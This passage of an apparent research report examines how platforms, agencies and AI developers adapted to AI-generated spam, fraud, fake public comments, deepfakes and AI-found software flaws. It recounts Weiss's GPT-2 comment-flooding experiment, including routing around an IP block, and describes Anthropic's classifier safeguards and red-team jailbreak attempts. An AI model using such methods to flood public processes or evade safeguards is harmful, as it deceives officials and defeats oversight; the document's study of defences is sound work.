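| April 2025 | 20,000 | 18% | 91,000 | ChannelNews |
| September 2025 | 30,000 | 28% | 77,000 | Deezer |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | 97,000 | Deezer |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | not given | | TechCentral.ie |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | 95,000 | Deezer |
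| June 2026 | 90,000 | over 50% on peak days | about 90,000 | Deezer |

The number of other tracks (fourth column) hardly changed, so AI-made music came on top of what musicians were already uploading. Deezer keeps improving its detector, but if the increase had come only from better detection, the number of other tracks would have fallen.

Few people listen to these tracks, which made up 1% to 3% of streams in 2026. Deezer found that up to 85% of the tracks' streams in 2025 were fraudulent. In streaming fraud, someone uploads tracks, has software play them and collects royalties from a pool that honest musicians share. With thousands of tracks, the fraudster can spread the plays so thinly that no single track stands out.

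Across Deezer's whole catalogue, 8% of streams in 2025 were fraudulent. AI-made tracks accounted for about 0.5% of all streams that November, according to Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer*, so they could have produced only about a twentieth of the fraud. Even at 3% of streams, they could have produced only about a third. Most streaming fraud evidently used other music. One of Deezer's defences, withholding royalties on the fake plays it detects, applies whether people or AI made the track.

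Deezer's other defences depend on identifying AI-made music. Its detector looks for traces that music generators leave in the sound, usually too faint for people to hear. Deezer keeps the tracks it detects out of its recommendations and playlists, and has labelled them since June 2025. In July 2026 it announced that it would delete those used for fraud or not played for six months.

Labels help only if listeners can't judge for themselves, and a survey Deezer commissioned suggests they can't. Of 9,000 people in eight countries, 97% failed to tell two AI-made songs from one real one. Someone who guessed separately for each song would get all three right one time in eight, so the 3% success rate is worse than chance. Many people probably took the AI-made songs for real ones.

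### What the defences cost honest users

Someone who is only after money has a reason to submit junk when

*p* × *r* > *c*

where *r* is the reward, *p* the chance of getting it and *c* the cost of producing and sending one item. Language models reduce *c* to almost nothing, so a tiny chance of a reward is enough. An operator can raise the cost, lower the chance or cut the reward, and each of these also affects people who submit good work.

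Ending the bounty cut *r* to zero. Stenberg accepted that this would also discourage some skilled researchers who had been finding real flaws for money.

A fee raises *c*. curl paid about $1,150 per confirmed flaw on average, so a report with a 1% chance of being genuine was worth about $11.50 to its sender. A $12 deposit, returned only for genuine reports, would have made such reports unprofitable. A researcher who is right half the time would have earned $575 per report on average and lost $6 in deposits. Stenberg still rejected fees, because collecting money from many countries is a burden and some people with real findings would not pay. He also thought many people who sent slop sincerely believed they were helping, and a small fee might not deter them.

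Caps on volume have little effect on honest users when abusive use far exceeds normal use. Hardly any author writes three books a day, and Amazon lets those who need more ask for an exception. A cap would not have helped Clarkesworld if most of the 500 machine-written stories came from different people.

Caps and bans fail if people can open new accounts freely, and an identity check prevents that. It also excludes people who have good reasons to hide who or where they are. Clarke mentioned blocking submissions from people who mask their location, but a writer under a repressive government might need to mask theirs.

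Detection lowers *p*, but it harms people whose work the software wrongly flags. Deezer claims that it flags fewer than one in 10,000 human-made tracks. At 90,000 such tracks a day, fewer than nine a day would wrongly lose their place in its recommendations. The ratio of correct flags to wrong ones is far better than a school could expect from an essay detector, partly because half the uploads are AI-made. Deezer labels a whole album if it detects even one AI-made track, so a human-made song on that album can carry the label too. It doesn't usually label music that a person made with some help from AI.

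Refusing all submissions reduces *p* to zero for everybody. The curl team refused all security reports throughout July 2026 so that its members could rest. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), Stenberg reported that nothing had gone wrong as far as he knew and that several other projects had done the same, but that he couldn't yet tell whether attackers had gained an advantage. Anyone who found a real flaw on 1 July had to wait until August to report it through the official channel. Government agencies that must accept public comments, including automated ones, don't have this option.

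### Were any defences ready before the flood?

Deezer has the best claim to having adapted before exposure. Its head of research told Michigan Public (2025) that his team had spent two and a half years on the detector, so work began between mid-2022 and early 2023, depending on whether he counted back from the launch or from the interview. The detector was running when AI-made tracks were 10% of uploads, and by the time they reached half, Deezer had kept them out of its recommendations for more than a year. But he also said that the team "started seeing" such music on the platform and wondered what it was, so a mild form of the problem seems to have prompted at least some of the work. This sequence fits the argument for iterative deployment better than the argument for early warning.

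The detector also shows the limits of an early start. Deezer's researchers acknowledged in 2025 that it could recognise only the output of certain generators and that people could get around it. The company has since reported progress on detecting music from generators it has no examples of.

Elsewhere, platforms mostly had general tools that they could tighten quickly once the trouble started. None had a quick and easy way to judge whether a plausible text was any good, although warnings about spam dated back to the GPT-3 paper of 2020. curl was particularly vulnerable because it had relied on the effort of writing a convincing report to deter bad ones. Stenberg recognized the problem in January 2024 and predicted more AI-written rubbish, yet the project kept paying for reports for another two years. The delay is excusable because the bounty also brought in reports of real flaws, and in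 July 2025 he still wanted the rest of the year to weigh the options.

The defences are still spreading unevenly. Górny (2026), who helps maintain Gentoo, a version of Linux, wrote in *The next circle of security hell* that nearly every bug bounty had closed because of slop, and that reports kept coming anyway. Things were better for Stenberg, who wrote in a weekly note in August that reports to curl had become rather rare, though he had just banned someone for an AI-written one.

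### What operators' figures leave out

Almost every number here comes from the operator that had the problem, and an operator can count only what it recognises. Clarke said he had probably let some machine-written stories through the first check, either because he missed them or gave the writer the benefit of the doubt. He also kept his criteria secret so that spammers couldn't learn from them, which is sensible but means nobody else can check his count. Stack Overflow's "thousands" came from moderators judging by eye in the first week.

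Some firms have a reason to exaggerate. Deezer has sold its detector to other companies since January 2026, and a reputation for fighting AI-made music sets it apart from larger rivals. Its releases also reuse old numbers. The April 2026 release puts the fraudulent share of AI-made streams at 85% in the main text but "up to 70%" in the closing notes.

A shop like Amazon has the opposite incentive, because it earns money from the books on its site and buyers might trust it less if it announced that many were machine-written. Amazon said it had seen no spike in the number of titles, but it gave no figures and did not address their quality. The total would not have changed if machine-written books had replaced others one for one.

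curl's record is easier to trust because the project publishes the reports it rejects as well as the ones it accepts, so outsiders can judge for themselves whether Stenberg was right to call them slop. But he wrote about curl because it was in trouble. Ruby, Node and Rails had no flood to write about, and without HackerOne's comparison their quiet year would not appear in this history at all.

### The five dates for platforms

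| Date | Online platforms |
|---|---|
| First specific warning | February 2018 for bots on social media, from Brundage and colleagues; May 2020 for machine-written spam, in OpenAI's GPT-3 paper |
| Exposure | 30 November 2022 for text; by January 2025 for music, when Deezer was receiving 10,000 AI-made tracks a day |
| First widely reported incident | Early December 2022, the ChatGPT answers on Stack Overflow |
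| First formal rule | Early December 2022, Stack Overflow's ban |
| Routine practice | From 2025 at Deezer; not yet reached across platforms in November 2026 |

Like courts, platforms adapted after an incident, but their first rule came within days. The timing of later responses varied widely. Amazon may have acted before it had a flood of its own, whereas Wikipedia took more than two and a half years to extend quick deletion to AI-written articles. In July 2026, Deezer said it was still the only music streaming service that labelled AI-made tracks, although it had been offering its detector to competitors for six months.

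## Rules made before the harm appeared

Schools, courts, journals and platforms are a biased sample, so a fairer test includes institutions that made rules early. US federal agencies put a check on automated public comments more than two years before ChatGPT was released. Texas and California restricted faked recordings of politicians in 2019, well before the 2024 elections, when many people expected such recordings to be widespread.

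### The fake comments of 2017

When a US federal agency proposes a regulation, it must invite public comments and answer those that raise a significant issue. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission, the telecoms regulator, proposed to repeal its "net neutrality" rules, which barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites. It received more than 22 million comments. The New York attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, and that a campaign funded by the broadband industry had submitted millions of them (Arbel 2021).

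Both sides of the net neutrality debate cheated. In a statement included in the Administrative Conference of the United States' *Adoption of Recommendations* (2021), the law professor Richard Pierce notes that internet providers paid consultants $8.2 million to generate comments against net neutrality, while one college student filed 7.7 million comments in favour.

The largest campaigns swapped synonyms in a fixed template, without using a language model. A sentence with eight slots and three options for each has 3⁸, or 6,561, versions. Analysts could find these comments afterwards because the comments shared a template.

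### Max Weiss's experiment

*Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites* describes how Max Weiss, a Harvard undergraduate, tested what would happen if the comments did not share a template. In October 2019, the federal agency that runs Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, was taking comments on Idaho's plan to make some recipients work. Weiss downloaded 18,896 comments on similar plans in 17 other states, replaced the place names with Idaho's, and used the edited comments to train GPT-2 further. He needed only the smallest version of the model, which was already public.

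The model wrote 179,034 different comments. Weiss read about 2,000, kept the 1,001 most coherent and relevant, and wrote a program to submit them at random intervals from an old laptop. After 897 comments, the website blocked his internet address, so the program sent the rest through servers in Seattle and Frankfurt. In just over four days, it submitted 55% of the 1,810 comments the agency received in total. Weiss put the cost at under $100. As soon as the comment period closed, he told the agency which comments were his and withdrew them.

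He then paid people online to judge whether comments came from a bot or a human. Of the 198 who took part, 108 passed a qualifying round that included some obvious fakes. They classified 49.6% of the remaining comments correctly, no better than chance. They judged 69% of the bot's comments and 67% of the human comments to be human, so they were mostly assuming that a person had written what they read.

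The survey slightly overstates how convincing the machine's comments were, because Weiss had thrown away about half of what he read and the judges spent an average of 13.5 seconds on each comment. An official who knows Medicaid might be better at spotting them, although one with thousands of comments to read may not have much more time for each. The website test is harder to dispute, because a self-described novice got every comment through.

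### What agencies did next

Weiss recommended a CAPTCHA, a small puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. Google offered a free version called reCAPTCHA. The General Services Administration (GSA) runs Regulations.gov, the site most federal agencies use for comments. In January 2020, GSA held a public meeting on fake comments, where a speaker suggested the "dreaded reCAPTCHA widget", according to Nextgov's *GSA Wants More Ideas To Stop Fake Commenters From Flooding Rulemaking Process* (2020). In July, seven months after Weiss's paper appeared, GSA's *Modernizing eRulemaking* (2020) announced a test of reCAPTCHA, partly to manage "software-generated comments".

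Weiss may deserve some of the credit. Latanya Sweeney, who edited the journal that published his paper, said in the Harvard Gazette's *How I hacked the government (it was easier than you may think)* (2020) that several federal groups were making changes because of it. But the 2017 scandal had also led to a Senate investigation, whose report came out two days before Weiss's program started, so GSA had more than one reason to act. GSA's announcement did not mention him.

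In June 2021 the Administrative Conference, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, adopted 17 nonbinding recommendations on mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments. It asked GSA to keep its human check and asked agencies with their own websites to consider adding one. It also asked agencies to flag comments they had identified as computer-generated, publish their policies, and use software that groups identical comments.

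These measures vary in how well they work against comments written by a language model. Grouping software is useful against form letters. Revesz (2024), in *Modernizing the Regulatory Comment Process*, reported that one agency had used it to reduce 300,000 comments to 30,000 distinct ones. It would do little against 179,034 comments that are all different. Flagging computer-generated comments requires someone to recognise them, which Weiss's judges couldn't do. The CAPTCHA ignores the text, so unlike the software that publishers built after the SCIgen scandal, it doesn't go out of date when the prose improves. But programs keep learning to solve the puzzles, as Weiss pointed out, and a CAPTCHA doesn't stop a person from pasting in a chatbot's work by hand.

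By November 2024 the CAPTCHA, the grouping software and an informal working group were in place and further checks were in preparation, according to Revesz, who ran the White House office that reviews regulations. In 2025 GSA gave outside organisations less than a week's notice before it stopped them from submitting comments directly from their own software. 404 Media reported in *The Government Just Made it Harder for The Public to Comment* that these organisations could still use the website, which 404 Media considered badly designed. Four years earlier the Administrative Conference had praised direct submission because it helped agencies manage large volumes of comments from identifiable senders. Ending it made automated submission harder for advocacy groups that had never hidden who they were.

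Congress has not made the advice binding. Regulatory Studies Center (2024) describes a bill that would have required agencies to determine, where practicable, whether a human had submitted each comment. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026), dated June 2026, would impose a similar duty and give every agency a year to write a policy on computer-generated comments. The Administrative Conference had already recommended such policies in 2021. Notice & Comment's *ACUS Update* (2026) reports that the Conference was seeking consultants to study how agencies process comments, with a plenary session to follow in December 2027 or June 2028.

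### Did the check on comments work?

No federal agency is publicly known to have faced a repeat of the 2017 flood of fake comments using a language model. *DOCKET* (2026), a study of 42.3 million comments, concludes that the record does not match the common belief that poor comments swamp the process. About a third of the time, commenters showed specialised knowledge, and agencies adopted commenters' wording in 11% to 26% of the provisions they rewrote.

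The CAPTCHA's effect is unknown because nobody knows how many comments machines have written. The 2026 bill would order the government's auditors to find out. Floods of comments are also rare. Marcum and Paine (2026), in *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, found that published comments on Regulations.gov rose from about 279,000 a year in 2008–2015 to 1.52 million a year in 2016–2025, mainly because a small number of proposals attracted huge campaigns. Most proposed rules are too obscure to attract fake comments. The FCC, which had the worst case, runs its own comment system, so GSA's check on Regulations.gov doesn't cover it.

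In June 2025 the air pollution authority for the Los Angeles region voted 7–5 against a rule to phase out gas-powered appliances, after receiving more than 20,000 emails opposing it. A newspaper investigation, reprinted by Government Technology, found that the emails were generated by CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered platform for advocacy campaigns. According to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*, the authority contacted about 175 of the supposed senders. Five replied, and three of them said they had not sent an email.

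Five replies are too few to determine how many of the emails were fake, and the authority never established that AI had written them. It is also unknown how the board would have voted without them. But the case shows how narrow the federal preparation was, since a CAPTCHA on a website does not screen email and a recommendation to federal agencies does not bind a regional one. The authority was still only considering a human check in 2026, nearly six years after GSA began testing one. A California state senator responded with a bill that would let public agencies ignore comments generated by AI.

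### Election deepfakes, from 2019 to the 2024 vote

Texas and California passed laws on election deepfakes in 2019, before any deepfake had disrupted an American election. Texas made it a crime to create and publish a deepfake video within 30 days of an election with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. California let candidates sue over deceptive recordings distributed with actual malice within 60 days of an election, unless a label disclosed the manipulation.

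Lawmakers already had examples of manipulated video to consider. Face-swapped pornography had harmed real women, and in 2018 BuzzFeed had published a video in which the actor Jordan Peele made Barack Obama appear to insult Donald Trump. In May 2019, while California was debating its bill, a video of Nancy Pelosi, slowed down with ordinary editing software to make her sound drunk, spread widely.

The next wave of rules followed an incident. On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a phone call in which an imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote. Eighteen days later, on 8 February, the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law that already banned most calls with artificial voices unless the recipient had agreed to them. That is very fast for a regulator. The FCC had opened an inquiry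 into AI and unwanted calls the previous November, which probably shortened the delay.

A week later, at the Munich Security Conference, 20 technology companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed an accord on deceptive AI content in that year's elections. They promised to develop tools for detecting and labelling it and to respond when it appeared on their services. The accord was voluntary and contained no penalties. It came before most of the year's elections but after the first serious incident, since a fake recording of an opposition leader had circulated in Slovakia two days before the vote there in September 2023.

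The predicted surge of AI election misinformation didn't come in 2024. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined 78 reported uses of AI in that year's elections and found that half involved no intent to deceive. Most of the deceptive items could have been made cheaply without AI. Meta said that AI content made up less than 1% of the election misinformation its fact-checkers rated, though that excludes misinformation they never saw.

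Kapoor and Narayanan's findings suggest that the forecast was wrong about the harm as well as the rules. If a liar can mislead people just as well by editing a real video, then cheaper fakes add little harm, and a law against them prevents little. The companies could reply that they removed the dangerous fakes before anyone noticed. That would leave traces, such as many removals or a marked difference between services with strict policies and those without. Companies' totals of blocked requests don't settle the matter, because someone whose request for a fake picture of a candidate was blocked may have wanted it as a joke.

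### Courts and California's later laws

In September 2024 California went further with two new laws. One covered a longer period before elections and many more kinds of deceptive content, and the other required large platforms to remove or label it. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody advertisement with an imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, sued at once. In October, a month before the election, federal judge John Mendez blocked most of the first law. In August 2025 he struck that law down as a violation of free speech and held that the second conflicted with the federal statute that protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

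Early rules on speech are particularly vulnerable to this kind of challenge. A state that restricts political speech has to show a serious harm and a narrow remedy, and both are difficult to show before the harm has happened. The FCC's ruling was much narrower. It covered calls that people had not agreed to receive, regardless of what the voice said.

### The five dates for comments and deepfakes

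| Date | Comments to US federal agencies | Election deepfakes in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| First specific warning | December 2019, from Weiss, for machine-written comments | 2018, from Brundage and colleagues |
| Exposure | 30 November 2022 | About 2023, when convincing voice cloning became cheap |
| First widely reported incident | 2017 for template comments; early 2026 for AI-assisted comments, at a regional agency | January 2024, the Biden call |
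| First formal rule | July 2020, GSA's test of reCAPTCHA | 2019, in Texas and California |
| Routine practice | By June 2021 on Regulations.gov; not reached across agencies with their own systems | Not reached |

GSA and the states both acted before exposure. GSA had already experienced a crude form of the problem, and it built a check that operates every day. The states had no such incident, and their laws have had little visible effect. Adaptation has to reduce the harm, so only GSA's check plausibly qualifies, and only in part.

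### What made early action possible

The early rules took little money or work. GSA paid no licence fee for Google's puzzle, the FCC only had to interpret an old statute, and a legislature can pass a law without hiring anybody to enforce it. Supervised essays, by contrast, take up lesson time every week. The more demanding parts of the comment problem, such as deciding how much weight to give a comment of unknown origin, remain undone. The Administrative Conference expressly left that question out of its recommendations.

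In each case, there was also a single agency that could act. GSA controls the form on Regulations.gov and can change it for hundreds of agencies at once, and the FCC has authority over phone calls. No single body has similar authority over homework in American schools.

Election dates are also known years ahead, which gave the companies a reason to sign their accord in February rather than the following year. GSA, however, acted on the comment system without a comparable deadline. A fixed date can also encourage rushed rules, as California found in 2024.

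The few cases that share these conditions were chosen because somebody acted early, so they can't show that a cheap rule with a deadline and someone responsible for it usually arrives in time. Recommendations from the Administrative Conference of the United States were also cheap, but five years later Congress was still considering whether to make agencies follow some of them.

### Demonstrations in place of incidents

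A demonstration shows that a harm is possible before anyone inflicts it. In principle, people can learn from it what they would learn from a small failure, without most of the damage, which would make it valuable to anyone who doubts that written warnings work. Disaster researchers have studied the related question of whether people prepare after a near miss.

Demonstrations don't always prompt institutions to act. Dehouche printed GPT-3's prose in 2021 and Sharples published a machine-written essay in May 2022, but schools did almost nothing. A head teacher who read Sharples's essay could still think it was somebody else's problem. Weiss, by contrast, used a live government website, counted the result and gave the evidence to the officials responsible, along with a remedy they could install.

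A more recent case is similar. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, describe how anyone who attached a file to a comment could state how many people it represented, up to 999,999, and the site would add that number to the public total. In July 2026 they tried it on a proposal with 310 comments, and by the next day the total was over a million. This didn't require AI, and the reCAPTCHA checked only that the commenter was human, not what they typed. GSA removed the question on 4 September. Marcum and Haddad don't know whether their post or the press coverage prompted the change, and the same uncertainty applies to Weiss.

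The loophole had probably misled people before the researchers published. Their sample of other proposals included a maintenance order for one type of Airbus aircraft, which showed 656,575 comments received and four posted. They couldn't prove that anyone had inflated the number received, but could think of no other explanation.

Demonstrations can themselves cause harm. Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the Biden call, said he had wanted to alert people to the danger of AI. The call did get the FCC to act, but the voters who answered could not have known it was meant as a warning, and the FCC fined him $6 million. Weiss tagged his comments so that officials could find and remove them, and he opposed criminal penalties for bot submissions because they would also deter researchers. Even a careful test can leave traces in the record. In October 2026, Marcum and Haddad's test docket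 still showed 1,037,743 comments received and 4,477 posted.

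## Deliberate head starts before full release

An AI developer can give a more orderly warning than Weiss or Kramer did by announcing what a model can do, delaying its full release, and giving selected people early access. Such a head start is the closest thing to a test of whether advance notice works, because it has a known start and the people who should prepare often get the model itself. It is still a poor test, because no comparable institutions went without the notice, and the developers chose the participants and published most of the results themselves.

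In 2019 OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2 by nine months. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, nine weeks before it offered the public a model of the same class. That summer OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 for 13 days.

### Nine months with GPT-2

OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes during 2019, from smallest to largest. The February version had 124 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Versions with 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion followed in May, August and November.

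*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explained that OpenAI feared people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others by email and automate abuse on social media. The delay let OpenAI study each size before releasing the next. It was also supposed to give other people time to adapt, including the public, who might learn "to mistrust everything they read a little more".

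OpenAI partnered with four outside research groups after long negotiations over a legal agreement. One group, at Cornell University, asked people to score the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the largest 6.91. OpenAI treated the small difference between the last two scores as a reason to release the largest version. Extremism researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on the writings of four ideologies and got usable propaganda for each. The other two groups, in Oregon and Texas, studied bias and detection.

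OpenAI's own detector was about 95% accurate on text from the largest model, in a test where half the passages were machine-written. On a real website in 2019, far fewer would have been, so a larger share of the detector's flags would have been false. If machines had written 1% of the posts and the detector had misclassified 5% of each kind, about five in six flags would have been false. OpenAI had estimated in August that a working system would need to be at least 99.9% accurate. In November it concluded that 95% was too low to rely on the detector alone.

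The tests also showed that a detector trained on a large model's text worked well on text from smaller models, but one trained on a small model's text did worse on text from larger ones. Anyone who prepared with only the February release would therefore have been less ready for the larger models released by autumn. OpenAI addressed this in May by publishing samples of text from all four models, including the two it was still holding back. This was one of the better ideas in the episode, because it gave people building detectors the text they needed without giving spammers the withheld models.

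OpenAI also watched public forums for signs of misuse. It found some discussion but nobody writing code, and its November announcement reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that skilled groups, such as state-backed hackers, are hard to observe, but the simplest explanation is that GPT-2 wasn't good enough to be worth misusing. OpenAI expected more misuse once the text became more reliable and coherent. If that explanation is right, nine months with GPT-2 exposed people to a problem too mild to teach them much.

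AI researchers did prepare. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington built a similar system, Grover, studied how to detect its output and withheld the largest versions. Another team built a tool that highlights unexpected words, which raised untrained people's success at spotting machine-written text from 54% to 72%. OpenAI testified in Congress and spoke to activists and to companies that disinformation campaigns might target. But OpenAI's timeline of the first six months, which lists about 20 steps by laboratories and researchers, mentions no school, court, journal or online platform that changed a rule or a tool.

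Solaiman and colleagues came close to warning schools. They expected that more organisations would need to track how people produce a text, such as how long it took to write, but mentioned the education system only as an example in brackets. Three years before ChatGPT, they also predicted that somebody would eventually offer an easy public service for producing machine-written text in bulk, which would help unskilled people misuse it, but they couldn't say when.

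Weiss's experiment, which OpenAI had no part in, is probably the best argument for the staged release. In October 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the largest GPT-2, Weiss used the smallest to generate 1,001 comments that a government website accepted. The weak public model let an outsider find a real gap, which an agency later partly closed. But the experiment also shows that OpenAI gained little by withholding the larger versions, at least against this kind of misuse.

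### Who got Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. The company's new general-purpose model, Claude Mythos Preview, was good enough at programming to find vulnerabilities, the software flaws attackers use to break in. Anthropic's launch page, *Project Glasswing*, names twelve launch partners, including Anthropic itself, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. It also mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

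Anthropic's reason was that attackers would soon have similar tools. It said no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to stop people from misusing such a model. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project, including power, water and healthcare providers. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) forecast that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months.

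Participants therefore had almost everything that schools lacked in 2022. They knew exactly what the danger was, had the tool and at least some money, and many employed people to fix software. A head start should work here if it can work anywhere.

### From finding a flaw to installing the fix

Mythos Preview found a serious flaw in wolfSSL, open-source software that helps billions of devices communicate securely. The flaw would have let an attacker forge certificates and run, for example, a fake bank website that looked genuine.

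After such a flaw is found, one of six outside security firms, or occasionally Anthropic, tries to reproduce it and judges how serious it is. If it is real and nobody has fixed it yet, the software's maintainers receive a private report. They have to confirm the flaw, then write, test and release a patch. Users then have to install the new version. The maintainers of wolfSSL have released their patch, but it protects only the devices that have received it.

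An old convention in the software industry is that whoever finds a flaw keeps the details secret for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. This gives users time to update, which they may need more than before, since Mythos took only 31 minutes to write a working attack on a Windows flaw that was already public, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*.

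Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), and its public dashboard (2026) give figures for the open-source part of the project. The May column covers only flaws rated high or critical, while the November column covers all flaws.

| Stage | 22 May 2026, serious flaws | 2 November 2026, all flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Found by the model | 6,202 | 37,966 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 | 6,376 |
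| Confirmed as real | 1,587 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 75 | 629 |

People had checked only 17% of the November findings. In October, when there were 29,000 findings, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) described the company as "bottlenecked on our human capacity". Many confirmed flaws were also waiting to be reported.

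In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most reports were less than 90 days old, maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and maintainers already had too much to do. Some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

The first reason no longer applies. Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published in June, counted 1,596 flaws of all kinds that Anthropic had reported and 97 that maintainers had fixed. By November those reports were well past 90 days old. Even if all 629 patches had gone to that first batch, about 60% of it would still have been unpatched. Some of the reports were probably duplicates or mistakes, and some flaws may have been fixed without an announcement, but these seem unlikely to explain most of the gap. Over the same months, the number of reported flaws without a patch roughly tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,500.

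Anthropic also said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. Maintainers are probably slower than that, because an average taken so early can include only flaws that had already been patched and leaves out the slower ones still waiting for a patch.

Nobody has a good count of how many users install the fixes. On its dashboard, Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once maintainers have released a fix, and warns that users may not have installed it. The credit rating agency Moody's found that flaws under active attack typically take three months to patch, according to an October 2026 headline in the magazine that published *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026).

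### A critic's count and a reply

The harshest assessment came from Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he examined Anthropic's ledger, a public list of the flaws it has reported or plans to report. Only 217 entries had the status "fixed". Between 8 September and 2 November, Anthropic added 11,813 findings to its total and marked 15 more as fixed. Another 1,654 entries were duplicates. Garrity called the result "a staggering failure".

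Garrity also looked for flaws credited to Anthropic in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities and found 442, about 0.5% of the year's entries. Attackers had used two of them. He took this as a sign that the danger had been overstated, and it may have been. But we'd also expect few exploited flaws if maintainers were fixing them before attackers found them, so we can't tell from these figures whether the head start was useful.

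Anthropic had not answered a request for comment when Poireault's article appeared. The most useful reply is Cornelißen's (2026) *Glasswing*, an analysis on a German website, which accepts Garrity's figures but disputes two of his interpretations. The dashboard counts 629 flaws with a fix released by maintainers, and the 217 are only those marked that way in the ledger. The ledger also omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products.

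The objection about partners matters far more. Maintainers had fixed only a small share of the flaws, whether the number was 217 or 629. But Mozilla alone found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. That is more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model, and more than the ledger's total for the whole open-source effort. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. By May the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, but Anthropic didn't give a total for how many they had fixed.

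Mozilla is probably the clearest case so far of an institution that used a head start to reduce a harm before the public got the capability. It owned the Firefox code, employed people who knew it, and could release the fix itself.

A comparison within Anthropic's own figures supports this. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could buy, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributed their speed largely to their fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. The comparison is rough because the customers' flaws may have been easier to fix, but the volunteers were not held back by the lack of a better model.

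Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), Schneier on Security complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic wouldn't release details. Some secrecy is unavoidable, since publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers. Anthropic partly addresses this by publishing a digital fingerprint of each report immediately and the text later, so anyone can check that the report hasn't changed in between. The fingerprint can't show whether a flaw is real or serious. In one count Cornelißen mentions, Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way.

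### What maintainers received

In October, Anthropic began offering open-source projects a faster, opt-in service, OSS Scanner, which sends reports that no person has checked. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) says that many projects are already overwhelmed and that the service suits those that can keep up with confirmed serious reports. The service relieves Anthropic's shortage of reviewers by leaving the checking to maintainers, who had even less time. By November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws, 3,225 of them without an independent check.

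curl's experience was mixed. Of the first 34 Anthropic reports that VulnCheck counted there, 19 weren't vulnerabilities, six were real but minor, and nine were still waiting for a verdict. According to DIGIT's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Excels at Finding Flaws. Fixes?* (2026), Stenberg also credited Anthropic with a significant flaw that curl fixed in October. At the end of that month curl stopped accepting private reports of minor and medium flaws, because there were too many from all sources. Anyone who finds one now has to post it in public.

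Anthropic had meanwhile found that many of its reports duplicated its own earlier findings. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company removed the duplicates from the November totals, so some were lower than in October. Maintainers had presumably already spent time on some of the duplicates.

GitHub, a site where programmers share and store code, tried the opposite approach with Microsoft. In November, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) described a pilot in which the two companies reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked private reports for six projects, so the volunteers didn't have to do the checking.

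Funding is also starting to give defenders a head start. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund in August for patching open-source software and automating parts of that work. The fund provides Claude credits, which should help with writing patches, but a volunteer still has to read each patch and decide whether to accept it.

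### The release of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. A week earlier, it had written that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough for such a release and knew of no other developer that had. It later said it had doubled the staff working on those safeguards in the month before the launch.

The safeguards rely on classifiers, separate AI systems that watch for risky requests. When one detects a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic also keeps all traffic for 30 days to look for attacks. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets round the safeguards in general, though the UK's AI Security Institute had made some progress towards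 one. Project Glasswing's partners got the same underlying model without some of these limits, under the name Claude Mythos 5.

The public therefore got most of the model's abilities on 9 June, but not the ones that had worried Anthropic. For hacking, the head start continued as long as the safeguards held and no other company released an equally capable model without them.

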